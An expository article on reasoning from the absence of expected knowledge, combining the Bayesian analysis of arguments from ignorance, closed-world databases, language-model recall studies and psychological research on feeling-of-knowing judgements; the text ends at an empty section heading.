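# Reasoning from the absence of expected knowledge in language models

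## What it means to infer something from a missing fact

A lack-of-knowledge inference is the conclusion that a claim is false because the reasoner has no record of it and would have one if it were true. For example, a traveller who doesn't find Hatfield among the stops listed for the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle concludes that the train doesn't stop there. The timetable doesn't state this, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that it lists every stop. The example comes from the philosopher Douglas Walton and is retold in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005). People also reason this way from memory when they reject a claim about their own past because they would surely remember it if it were true. *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) tested this habit experimentally. Can language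 models, the programs behind chatbots, also treat a gap in what they learned as a reason to doubt a claim?

Written out, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. I find no record of P.
2. I would find a record of P if P were true.
3. So P is probably false.

The hard part of inferring something from a missing fact is knowing that the fact would have turned up if it were true. For a claim checked against memory, this is a belief about one's own mind, as Mazor argues in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*.

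### When the argument from ignorance is sound

Scientists often argue from negative results. After a good trial, for example, they can reasonably say that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. Logic textbooks call this pattern the argument from ignorance, and since John Locke they have mostly treated it as a fallacy. Their stock example is the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

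Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, follows Walton in tracing the difference between good and bad arguments from absence to the premise that a record would exist if the claim were true. If that premise is true, the argument is an ordinary valid one: if P were true, there would be a record; there is no record; therefore P is false. If no record would exist even if P were true, the conclusion does not follow. For example, the absence of bear tracks around a cabin is a good reason to think that no bear has visited if the ground is covered in snow, but no reason if it is bare rock.

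Few sources are perfect, so the premise usually holds only with some probability. Stephens works out this case too. If a piece of evidence is more likely when a claim is true than when it is false, then looking for that evidence and not finding it must lower the claim's probability for anyone who starts out uncertain, though the drop may be tiny. Stephens argues this against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Donald Rumsfeld invoked when inspectors had failed to find weapons in Iraq.

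The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" holds when the evidence would be missing whether or not the claim is true. Someone who never looks at the snow will see no tracks even if a bear came. If a friend in the cabin covers up every bear track, clean snow is not evidence that no bear came. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, add the example of Bertrand Russell's teapot, a china teapot orbiting the Sun that is too small for anyone on Earth to detect. We would have no evidence of the teapot even if it existed, so the lack of evidence should not change anyone's belief. People who dismiss the teapot do so because it was absurdly unlikely to begin with.

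The ghost argument infers that something exists from a lack of evidence *against* it, and Hahn and colleagues use the example of a staff picnic to argue that this doesn't make it different in kind. The organiser reports that a colleague, Smith, "hasn't said that he's not coming". The listener learns almost nothing from this if nobody has replied yet, but can conclude that Smith is coming if everybody has. In between, the listener's confidence should rise with the number of replies. These cases differ in coverage, meaning how completely a source records the kind of fact in question.

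Hahn and colleagues then had 72 Cardiff undergraduates rate arguments from a library catalogue, a newspaper archive, a train timetable and hospital notes. Ghost-type arguments averaged 3.36 on a scale up to 10, clearly above zero. In the library catalogue case they were rated 6.16, higher than the 4.0 for the more familiar inference from "the catalogue does not say it is there" to "it is not there". So an argument's form does not determine its strength. Hahn and colleagues argue that the ghost argument is weak because nobody has a test that would reliably detect ghosts, and because they were improbable from the start.

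### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, turns this into a formula with three inputs. The prior, p, is the probability the reasoner gave the claim before searching. Expected recall, r, is the probability that the reasoner would retrieve the fact if the claim were true. The chance of a false record, f, is the probability that the reasoner would find what looks like a record of the claim if the claim were false.

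A search can come up empty in two ways. Either the claim is true and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − r), or the claim is false and no false record turned up, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability that the claim is true, given no record, is the share of the total that comes from missed truths:

P(true | no record) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Hahn and colleagues analyse drug tests using the complement of this formula, which gives the probability that the claim is *false*. In their terms, r is the test's sensitivity.

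Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false (p = 0.5) and there are no false records (f = 0). With r = 0.95, the formula gives 0.025 / 0.525, or about 0.05, so the claim is now very probably false. With r = 0.10, it gives 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.47, so the reasoner has learned almost nothing from the search. With r = 0, as in the teapot case, the probability stays at 0.5. The table adds an intermediate value of r and a claim that was likely from the start.

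| Expected recall (r) | Probability left if p = 0.5 | Probability left if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The right-hand column shows that failing to recall a fact does not prove a claim false. Even if a reasoner would recall the fact 95 times in 100, failing to recall it should lower the claim's probability from 0.9 to just under one third.

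False records weaken the inference further. If a reasoner recalls a true claim with probability r and "remembers" a false one with probability f, an empty search multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − r)/(1 − f). When r equals f, this fraction is 1, and the empty search is not evidence for or against the claim.

However, a reasoner can't observe r directly and has to estimate it, and a bad estimate does more harm than a bad memory. Somebody whose true r is 0.10 but who believes it is 0.95 will give the even-odds claim a probability of 0.05 when the right figure is 0.47, and so will confidently deny something that may well be true.

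### Where a language model's expected recall comes from

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. A chatbot is a language model further trained to answer questions and follow instructions.

A language model learns from its training data, which are texts such as web pages, books and computer code. These data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff.

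Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, which in large models are billions of numbers, to improve its predictions. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from these weights after training, without consulting the training texts, other documents, or a search engine. This knowledge is not stored as a list of entries, so neither the model nor its developers can identify a missing fact by looking for a blank entry.

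A model's expected recall of a true fact, r, is the product of three probabilities: that the fact was in the training data, that training stored it in the weights if it was there, and that the prompt (the text the user supplies) retrieves it if it was stored. One low probability is therefore enough to make an inference from a missing fact unreliable. If the three are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, r is only about 0.49.

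A fact may be missing from a model's training data because nobody wrote it down, because it was private, or because it came after the cutoff. Obscurity matters too. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web-scale training data as steeply skewed, with most knowledge appearing infrequently. For events after the cutoff, fame no longer indicates whether the model would know about them. "I would have heard of it" is a good argument about a presidential election held ten years before the cutoff, but worthless for one held a month after.

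A model can read a fact during training and keep no usable trace of it, or learn the fact and later forget it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts a model gains and forgets over stretches of 20,000 training steps, and relates both to how often the facts appear. Repetition helps a model retain facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares a small model's answers with its training texts, and finds that accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers were frequent in those texts as on questions whose answers were rare.

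Model size helps too. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and checked the results against bibliographic databases. Among the 16 models in their main analysis, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, and the number of weights and the number of publications on the topic explained 60% of the variation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to estimate r, since both numbers are available before anyone asks the question. But the experiment did not separate storage from retrieval, and the models chose which references to name.

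*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether a prompt can retrieve it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at that club.

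GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could generate intermediate reasoning first. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

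If one treats these results as values of r, an immediate failure to recall would lower the probability of an even-odds claim from 0.5 to between 0.21 and 0.25, and a failure after reasoning would lower it to about 0.1. That is evidence, though well short of proof, and Wikipedia is about as favourable a source as one could pick. These estimates are also rough, because the test for "known" was strict and because checking a claim, which already contains its answer, differs from answering a question. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones once the models could choose from a list, so r may well be higher when a model judges a statement than when it must produce the missing name.

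### Closed worlds and open worlds

Long before language models, computer scientists adopted conventions for interpreting facts missing from a database. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defined the two still in use. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not recorded counts as false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry connecting Air Canada flight 103 with Vancouver and Toulouse, the flight is assumed not to connect the two cities. Under the open-world assumption, anything not recorded stays unknown.

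Reiter's small example shows why the closed-world rule is attractive. A database covers four teachers and three students and holds four facts about who teaches whom. For one of the students, two teachers have no entry. Asked who does not teach this student, the closed-world rule returns those two teachers. The open-world rule returns nobody, because the database contains no statement that anyone does *not* teach anyone. To get the sensible answer under the open-world rule, someone would have to enter the eight pairs that do not hold, and in a database of any size the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. However, the closed-world rule assumes total knowledge of the domain, and its conclusions are provisional. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) gives the example of a database that lists Chilly as a bird but has no entry for Chilly flying. The rule yields the conclusion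 that Chilly does not fly, until someone adds the entry.

In the formula, the closed-world assumption sets r to 1, so the probability of a claim without a record drops to zero. Under the open-world assumption, a missing record leaves the claim's probability unchanged. A lack-of-knowledge inference lies between the two and requires a value of r for the particular claim.

Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975), in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, recognized that people have to reason in this middle ground. They were building SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography by dialogue. They pointed out that a catalogue of lunar rocks is closed, so if it lists no basaltic rocks, the astronauts brought none back. If a limited database lists no American volcanoes, we can only answer "I don't know" when asked whether there are any. Open worlds also contain closed sets. Most American adults can say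 at once that Moldavia is not a US state, even if they could not name all fifty, but they cannot say that no American town has that name. Which sets are closed depends on what each person knows, so a set that is closed for one person may be open for another.

SCHOLAR could reach a negative answer in two ways. It could find a contradiction, for example that São Paulo is not in Chile because it is in Brazil. If it found none, it could make a lack-of-knowledge inference. It had no record of São Paulo being a port and nothing that ruled it out, but it had less important cities recorded as ports, so São Paulo would probably have been recorded as one too if it were. This is a crude estimate of r by comparison with similar facts. It can fail, as it did for a person in one of the dialogues who said that Venezuela was the only South American country making money from oil, when others were too, in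 smaller amounts.

When a language model rejects a false claim in a test, it may have learned a fact that contradicts the claim, so the rejection alone doesn't show that the model can reason from absence.

### "False", "unknown" and an invented answer

Suppose a user asks a model whether a certain long-dead chemist won a Nobel Prize, and the model has a good deal of information about the chemist but none about a prize. There are few winners, and their names appear throughout the training data, so r is high and "no" is a well-founded answer. If the user asks whether the same chemist won a swimming medal at school, the model again has no record, but r is close to zero, so the right answer is "I don't know". Researchers call declining to give a specific answer abstention. Answering "Yes, in 1911" to either question would be a hallucination, a specific statement that a model presents as fact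 without support.

"False" describes the world, while "unknown" describes the state of the evidence. Confusing them leads to errors in measurements as well as answers. *LLMpedia* (2026) has language models write encyclopedia articles from their own knowledge and then checks the claims. Its automatic checker marks a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts it, and "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't address it. The paper warns that a checker without this rule would overcount false claims. The rule is sensible when the evidence has gaps, but it also rules out the inference from the timetable, which *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allows if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question.

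A denial can be a hallucination too. If r is low, the claim "that never happened" has no more support than an invented date, although it sounds more cautious.

Instructions can make a model more likely to invent an answer. Smith and colleagues told their models to provide only a list of references, without commentary. They recorded one refusal in 912 requests, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered on every topic, though its references scored 0.054 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

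## How people treat a missing memory as evidence

Gentner and Collins asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon, and he was quite certain that he hadn't. When they asked how he knew, he laughed and said that "it's not something that one would forget". They pressed him, and he began listing the presidents he had seen in person, John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. Nobody has a memory of failing to meet Nixon, so he relied on his belief that he would have remembered it if it had happened.

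Gentner and Collins concluded from interviews like this one that the inference is stronger when the event is important and when the person knows a lot about the subject. Most people could meet an undersecretary in the diplomatic corps and forget it, so for them, having no memory of such a meeting is weak evidence that it never happened. An expert in foreign affairs, though, would expect to remember even a minor diplomat. Importance and knowledge both raise expected recall, r. Other evidence can still count against the inference. If the man had lived in San Clemente when Nixon did, he would have had some reason to think they had met, and would have had to weigh that against having no memory of it.

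### Judging what somebody else would remember

Gentner and Collins then gave short scenarios to 14 undergraduates, who rated how likely various events were on a scale from −5 ("absolutely certain no") to +5 ("absolutely certain yes"). There were ten basic scenarios, each in several versions. In the simple version of the bird scenario, someone has seen an oriole and a starling, and the student rates how likely it is that this person has also seen a robin. In another version, a niece who knows a lot about birds remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but doesn't remember ever seeing a robin, and the student rates how likely it is that she has seen one and forgotten. Some students instead read about a five-year-old niece who knows very little about birds. The researchers also replaced the robin with a wren, which they took to be less memorable.

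The average rating fell from 1.26 in the simple versions to −0.78 when the character could not remember the event. That second average was −1.46 for expert characters and −0.10, close to neutral, for novices. Ratings fell further for memorable events, from 2.39 to −0.97, than for less memorable ones, from 0.12 to −0.59.

This roughly matches the Bayesian formula, in which a failure to remember counts for more when r is high. But the memorable events also started higher, so they had more room to drop. When the character could not remember, the remaining difference between memorable and less memorable events was not statistically significant. The comparison of experts and novices also has a weakness, at least in the bird scenario, because a five-year-old has had less time to see a robin, so her age affects the prior as well as r.

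People may judge whether they know enough about a subject to treat a missing memory as evidence by noticing how many similar facts come to mind during the search. Gentner and Collins tested this idea in a second experiment, again with 14 students. If the idea is right, someone who can recall five birds but not a robin would trust the gap more than someone who can recall only two other birds.

In one of the new scenarios, Walter has been watching a television series about American officials. He remembers programmes about either two officials or five, but none about the governor of Maryland. His failure to remember counted for less when he remembered five, although the hypothesis predicted that it would count for more. The average rating fell from 1.66 to 0.34 with two remembered items, but only from 1.81 to 1.18 with five.

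This may be partly because a longer list makes another item of the same kind more likely. But that effect raised the simple ratings by only 0.15, too little to explain the 0.84 rise in the ratings given a failed memory. Gentner and Collins suggested that the students had focused on the list because the scenarios no longer described what the character knew. So the result is evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive.

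In both experiments, the students judged the memories of invented characters. Gentner and Collins chose this method because people's own knowledge is difficult to manipulate. The students believed that a missing memory can be evidence, but they never had to search their own memories, find nothing and decide what to conclude.

### Remembering that something did not happen

Other psychologists have tested people's own memories, usually by showing them a list and later asking them to tell its items from new ones, called lures. Mazor describes a 1977 experiment by Brown, Lewis and Monk in which the items were names. People were especially confident when they correctly said that their own name had, or had not, been on the list.

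Familiarity alone cannot explain the second result. Your own name is familiar whether or not you have just read it on a list, so if you accepted whatever felt familiar, you would tend to accept your name even when it wasn't on the list. To reject it confidently, you need to know that you would have noticed and remembered it.

Psychologists call this pattern the mirror effect. The items that people recognise most easily when they were on the list are also the ones they reject most easily when they weren't. Brown and colleagues also found it for the name of a person's home town, and for uncommon words compared with common ones. Gentner and Collins cite a similar result from a study by Brewer and Treyens, in which people tried to recognise objects from a room they had been in. Of the objects that hadn't been there, people were most confident in rejecting those that would have stood out.

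*If It Happened, I Would Remember It* (Ghetti and Alexander, 2004) came closer to the Nixon case by asking people about their own childhoods. The study interviewed 120 children aged five, seven or nine and 40 undergraduates. The interviewer described eight events supposedly reported by a parent, but only four had happened. Some of the false events were striking, such as meeting a favourite famous person or being attacked by a big black bird, and others were less so, such as taking a summer craft class. Participants rejected 76% of the striking false events and 66% of the others.

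The five-year-olds rejected only about half of the false events, compared with 76–82% in the older groups. In a separate study with the same stories, five-year-olds had rated the striking events as more memorable. Yet when the interviewer said the events had happened at age three, five-year-olds rejected striking and less striking events equally often, 47% of the time. When the interviewer said the events had happened only a year earlier, they rejected the striking ones more often. Having a sense of r and using it to reject a claim are therefore separate abilities, and a test of this inference in language models would have to measure both.

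One of Ghetti and Alexander's results fits the theory badly. Adults rated implausible events as more memorable than plausible ones, but plausibility made no difference to how often anyone rejected a false event. If people combined the evidence as the formula recommends, they should have rejected implausible events more often, both because those events were less likely to begin with and because people expected to remember them.

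### Do people really reason this way?

The mirror effect might arise without any reasoning about memory. An uncommon word that was not on the list feels less familiar than a common one, because people see it less often. Several theories hold that studying a list makes its uncommon words feel more familiar than its common ones. People who answered "yes" to whatever felt familiar would then produce the mirror effect without asking themselves what they would have remembered.

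Wixted (1992), in *Subjective Memorability and the Mirror Effect*, tested both explanations. In one experiment, 72 students studied 150 words, a third of them common, a third uncommon and a third so rare that most students did not know their meaning. They then had to pick these words out from among new ones. In another, 36 students predicted how likely they would be to recognise words of each kind.

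| Kind of word | Old words recognised (of 25) | New words wrongly accepted (of 25) | Predicted chance of recognition (median, 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 15.97 | 4.35 | 8.0 |
| Uncommon | 18.51 | 3.78 | 6.4 |
| Rare | 18.03 | 4.57 | 4.6 |

Familiarity doesn't easily explain why students wrongly accepted new rare words most often, since these must have been the least familiar items in the test. The other explanation doesn't fit the students' predictions well. Students expected to remember common words best, so they should have found new common words the easiest to reject, but they didn't. Wixted asked about memorability in two further ways and still found no sign that students knew uncommon words were easier to recognise.

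However, the results for rare words do fit the idea that people reason from memorability. Students expected to forget these words, so they had little reason to treat not remembering one as proof that it wasn't on the list.

Mazor replies that people can use knowledge about their memory without being able to report it, much as they use the grammar of their native language. Wixted also acknowledged that people might learn which words are memorable while taking the test. Mazor's reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because stated beliefs that match people's answers support it, while those that don't match can be explained by saying people may have other beliefs they can't report.

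A better test is to change people's beliefs about their memory and see whether their answers change. Strack, Förster and Werth did this in 2005, in experiments that Mazor recounts. They led one group to believe that common words are more memorable, and another to believe that uncommon words are. In a later memory test, each group was more likely to answer "new" to the kind of word it believed to be memorable.

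In one of these experiments, participants formed their own impressions of which words were memorable, without being told. Common words are easier to recall freely, while uncommon ones are easier to recognise, so the researchers gave each group a different kind of memory test beforehand to create opposite impressions. The participants' answers in the main test again followed these impressions. This is good evidence that a belief about r can cause people to reject something, whether or not the belief is correct.

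However, Rotello (1999), in *Metacognition and Memory for Nonoccurrence*, had looked for the same strategy in four experiments and found no evidence of it. People's judgments of how salient the items were did not predict their responses to lures. Instructions designed to change the supposed strategy did not change people's answers, and their confidence did not follow the predicted pattern. The result for the instructions is the hardest to reconcile with the work of Strack and colleagues, who changed people's answers by changing their beliefs.

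*Memory for nonoccurrences* (Ghetti, 2003) then reported two experiments that supported the strategy. In the second, as Ghetti and Alexander describe it, participants saw 35 drawings from one category, such as objects, and five from another, such as four-legged animals. Nine-year-olds and adults were better at rejecting new drawings from the small category than from the large one. When the experimenter added a loud noise and led them to expect a lot of forgetting, they accepted more new drawings from the large category but still rejected those from the small one. They responded as if they had reasoned that they might have forgotten another object, but not another animal.

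A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that a new animal resembles only five of the drawings people have seen, while a new object could be confused with 35. Wixted had similarly suggested that people may reject a lure word because it has little in common with the words on the list.

Reasoning from memorability best explains cases where an item stands out, such as one's own name or a meeting with a famous person. It also explains why new beliefs about memory can change people's answers. It does not explain Rotello's results, or why students reject uncommon words so well even though they believe those words are forgettable. Resemblance and familiarity can explain many ordinary rejections, but not why a false belief about memory would affect people's answers. People probably use both methods. Dobbins and Kroll (2005), in *Distinctiveness and the Recognition Mirror Effect*, claim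 only that some mirror effects may arise because people adjust how much evidence they require based on how distinctive an item is.

### When a suggestion changes the estimate

Even people who reason from memorability may be poor at predicting what they would remember. In *The Illusion of Knowing*, Simpson, Saito and Brady (2026) describe mixed evidence on whether people can predict which images will be remembered.

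A false message about whether people have seen a picture before can also change how memorable they judge it to be. Wan, Nash and Pennington (2025), in *Are memorability judgements suggestible?*, ran five online experiments with 1,544 people. Participants saw 50 pictures, then rated the memorability of a second set. Some new pictures in the second set came with a message falsely saying that the participant had already seen them. In the first four experiments combined, people rated these pictures at 3.44 for memorability on a six-point scale, compared with 3.59 for new pictures without a message. The effect almost disappeared in the fourth experiment, which used pictures of hamsters instead of horses, but returned in the fifth, which had 886 participants and used pictures of landscapes, buildings and plants.

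The effect is small, but it shows how the inference can fail. A person hears that something happened, finds no memory of it and concludes that it must have been forgettable. The missing memory then no longer counts against the claim. This is sensible if the source is trustworthy, because the person has learned something about their memory, but if the claim is false, the person loses a reason to doubt it. Wan and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why people in other studies have come to remember childhood hot-air balloon rides that they never took.

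### Fast and slow ways of not knowing

People who find nothing in memory often say "I don't know", and they can do so very quickly. In 1981 Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that this decision has two stages. First, people search memory for anything relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they say "I don't know" straight away. If they find something, they examine it to see whether it answers the question, and when it doesn't, their "I don't know" takes longer.

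Suppose you have read that nobody knows where a certain painter was born. If someone asks you about the birthplace, you will recall that statement and have to consider it before saying you don't know. Oddly, you could give the same answer faster if you had read nothing about the birthplace.

Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, looked for this pattern in readers of short stories. They asked some questions about things a story explicitly described as unknown, and others about things the story gave no information about. Under certain conditions, readers answered "don't know" faster to the second kind. Their speed was also related to how familiar the question seemed.

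Klin and colleagues took this to support the view that people quickly judge what they know by first checking how familiar the question is. This idea also appears in theories of the feeling of knowing. If this view is right, a fast "I don't know" does not always follow a thorough search, and someone who stopped after checking only how familiar the question is has a lower r.

*Inference from ignorance* (1998) describes a different way of using ignorance, called the recognition heuristic. Someone who has heard of Munich but not of Hamm can guess that Munich is the larger city, and will be right. This works because larger cities tend to be better known. Not having heard of Hamm is a reason to think that it is probably smaller, but a poor reason to think that it doesn't exist.

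### Mazor's case for a model of one's own mind

Mazor uses the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has no durians. The shopper then sniffs a mandarin, which smells as it should, and becomes more confident that there are no durians. The mandarin provides information about the shopper's sense of smell, and so about r, but not about what the shop sells.

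According to Mazor, inferences about absence depend on a self-model, a simplified representation of one's own perception, attention and memory. People can use this model to predict what they would see or remember if something were true, even in new situations. They may be unable to access much of it through introspection.

Mazor borrows two definitions of "knowing whether" from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier. Under the first, John knows whether P if he would know that P when P is true and that not-P when P is false. John can know in this way whether it is three o'clock yet by looking at a clock. Under the second, John would know that P if P were true, and he knows this about himself. Knowing whether he has met someone before usually fits the second definition, because not meeting a person leaves nothing to remember.

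The same point holds in an old model of vision, in which people detect a faint light with probability d when it is there but never directly detect its absence. When they detect nothing, they guess "yes" with probability g. If the light is absent, they are right with probability 1 − g, so their accuracy depends entirely on how they guess. To guess well, they need an estimate of d, which corresponds to r. Psychologists have mostly abandoned this model because perception comes in degrees, but Mazor argues that its successors have the same asymmetry.

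People can also misjudge their own perception. They notice an upside-down N among ordinary Ns at once, but when there isn't one, they search slowly through the letters before saying so. Mazor suggests that their self-model doesn't include the fact that the odd letter would have stood out, so they underestimate r and search more than they need to.

The philosopher Anna Farennikova holds that people can *see* that something is missing. If you return to your café table and your laptop is gone, you notice immediately because the scene doesn't match what you expected. In Mazor's variation, a waiter is standing in front of the table. The scene still doesn't match, but you don't conclude that the laptop is gone, because you know the waiter may be blocking your view of it. Your expectation might change when you notice the waiter, but it would then already take into account what you are able to see,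 which is what Mazor means by a self-model.

In another proposal, the brain needs no self-knowledge because it compares two signals. To decide whether a light is on, it could subtract the activity of neurons that respond to darkness from that of neurons that respond to light, and check whether the result is positive. Mazor accepts that this may work for evenly matched alternatives, such as movement to the left or right. But a brain is unlikely to have neurons that respond to the absence of cats, since they would fire almost all the time.

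People might also learn from practice when to give up. For example, after missing a target in a visual search, they take longer before they next answer "absent". They could do this by adjusting after each mistake, without any picture of their own abilities. Mazor replies with a 2022 experiment that he published with Stephen Fleming. On the first trial, people looking for a red dot among blue dots quickly and correctly said that there was none, however many blue dots there were. People whose displays also contained red squares took longer, especially when there were more items.

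This rules out learning *within* the experiment but not habits from earlier life, since everyone has spent years looking for coloured things. The examples of the mandarin and the waiter make a stronger case for a self-model, because people adjust at once to a situation they may never have practised, but both are imagined. The closest experimental counterpart comes from Strack and colleagues, whose participants acquired a new belief about their memory and applied it to the next test.

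## How people judge whether they ought to know something

Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still feel sure that they know it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, which is a judgement that one knows or would recognise an answer one doesn't have in mind. It is an obvious candidate for the source of the second premise of a lack-of-knowledge inference, "I would know it if it were true", since both are judgements about what one's memory can supply. How reliable the feeling is depends on the process that produces it, and psychologists have disagreed about that process since the 1960s.

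### Testing the feeling

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, reported two experiments with 22 and 16 people. The procedure, which became standard, has three steps:

1. People try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system.
2. For each question they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the right answer.
3. They take a multiple-choice test on the failed questions. For the planet question, the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

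Hart found the feeling to be a fairly accurate guide, in that people did better on the questions they expected to get right than on the others. Koriat (1995) notes that many later studies replicated the result.

A multiple-choice test is a rough measure of memory because people can guess, or rule out the wrong options. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) added two tests without answer options. In the first experiment, 32 students answered questions until they had missed 21, then ranked the missed questions by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answers. For some of these questions, the researchers flashed the correct answer on a screen, for about 27 milliseconds at first and slightly longer each time, until the student could read it. People read a briefly flashed word more easily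 if they have come across it recently, so an answer that has left some trace in memory might need fewer flashes. In the second experiment, some students saw the answer to each missed question for one second and later tried to recall it.

Nelson and colleagues measured accuracy with gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Test | Students | Gamma with feeling of knowing |
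|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, first experiment | 32 | 0.29 |
| Number of flashes needed | 32 | −0.16 |
| Multiple choice, second experiment | 43 | 0.28 |
| Relearning | 44 | 0.34 |

The second figure is negative because students needed fewer flashes when the feeling was stronger. All four figures differ reliably from zero, but they are small. A gamma of 0.29 means that when a student ranked two questions differently and later got only one of them right, the student had ranked that one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

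The feeling worked better at the extremes. For three questions per student, the researchers flashed meaningless symbols instead of the answer. Students still gave the correct answer 38% of the time for the question they had ranked highest, 13% for the middle one and 3% for the lowest. Some had probably thought of two answers at the start and given the wrong one first.

Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) found that they could predict students' later performance more accurately from how many people in general can recall an answer than from the students' own feeling that they knew it. If the same holds for estimates of expected recall, r, then "most people would know that" is a better reason to treat a gap in memory as evidence against a claim than "I feel that I would know that".

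### Looking up the answer in a directory

Hart thought that the mind has a monitor that directly detects whether an answer is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's file directory, which shows whether a file exists without anyone having to open it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for answers that aren't there, and it would easily explain why the feeling of knowing is accurate.

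Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had stronger feelings of knowing for forgotten answers that they had practised more. This could be because a monitor measured the strength of the stored memory, but people may instead have remembered practising and inferred that they ought to know the answer.

In Hart's account, people typically err by missing a weak memory. Hart supposed that a memory must be stronger to be recalled than to cause a feeling of knowing. Some memories would be too weak to cause the feeling but would still make the answer easier to relearn, so Hart expected people to be unable to predict relearning, but they could (0.34 in the table). A directory also doesn't explain why people have strong feelings of knowing about things they never stored.

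### Recognising the question

A second explanation is that people respond to how familiar the question is. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested this by asking people to say very quickly whether they already knew the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to work it out. After seeing 25 + 39, people were more likely to claim that they knew the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, which they had never seen. This early feeling therefore could not have come from partly recalling a stored answer.

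*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) separated the two influences using pairs of words. People saw one word, the cue, and had to recall its partner. Producing the partner words themselves, instead of reading them, improved people's recall but did not change their feelings of knowing. Rating how pleasant a cue word was beforehand made people feel more certain that they knew its partner, but did not help them recall it. A third experiment, with general-knowledge questions, was less clear-cut, because earlier exposure to the answers also raised the feeling of knowing.

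People who read the words in a question shortly before being asked it may mistakenly feel that they know the answer, even if nothing they read was about it. An unfamiliar question can cause the opposite error, making people feel that they don't know something that is in their memory.

### Counting what comes to mind

Koriat argues that people judge whether they know something by trying to remember it. Even when they fail, fragments come to mind, such as a first letter, a related name, or the place where they once heard it. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily they come, the stronger people's feeling that they know the answer. People can't tell directly which fragments are correct, so wrong ones also strengthen the feeling.

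In Koriat's experiments, summarised in *Illusions of Knowing* (1998), people studied a meaningless four-letter string, did another task, and then reported as many of its letters as they could. They next judged how likely they were to recognise the string among others, and took the recognition test. Their judgements rose with the number of correct letters they reported, but also with the number of wrong letters, even though wrong letters made successful recognition less likely.

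The judgements were still fairly accurate, because 90% of the letters people reported were correct. The judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with recognition, and the number of letters reported, right or wrong, had a correlation of 0.58, so there was no sign that people had access to anything beyond what had come to mind. This is the best evidence against Hart's monitor, though with nonsense strings people have little except the letters to base a judgement on.

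Judging whether you know something by what comes to mind creates an illusion of knowing if most of what comes to mind is wrong. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) gives the example of asking Israelis which US state Yale University is in. Nobody answered correctly, and 42% gave wrong answers, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% of them recognised it.

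The amount of information that comes to mind can't fully explain these judgements, however. Nelson and colleagues imagine someone who has forgotten the name of Abraham Lincoln's assassin but remembers the theatre, the month and the leg he broke leaping to the stage. These details would probably give the person a strong feeling of knowing the name, but the same details would not make them think they knew the assassin's shoe size. People know that books give his name but not his shoe size. Koriat allows that people can reason this way, especially late in a search, but prefers to call the result a judgement of knowing instead of a feeling.

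### Familiarity first, then fragments

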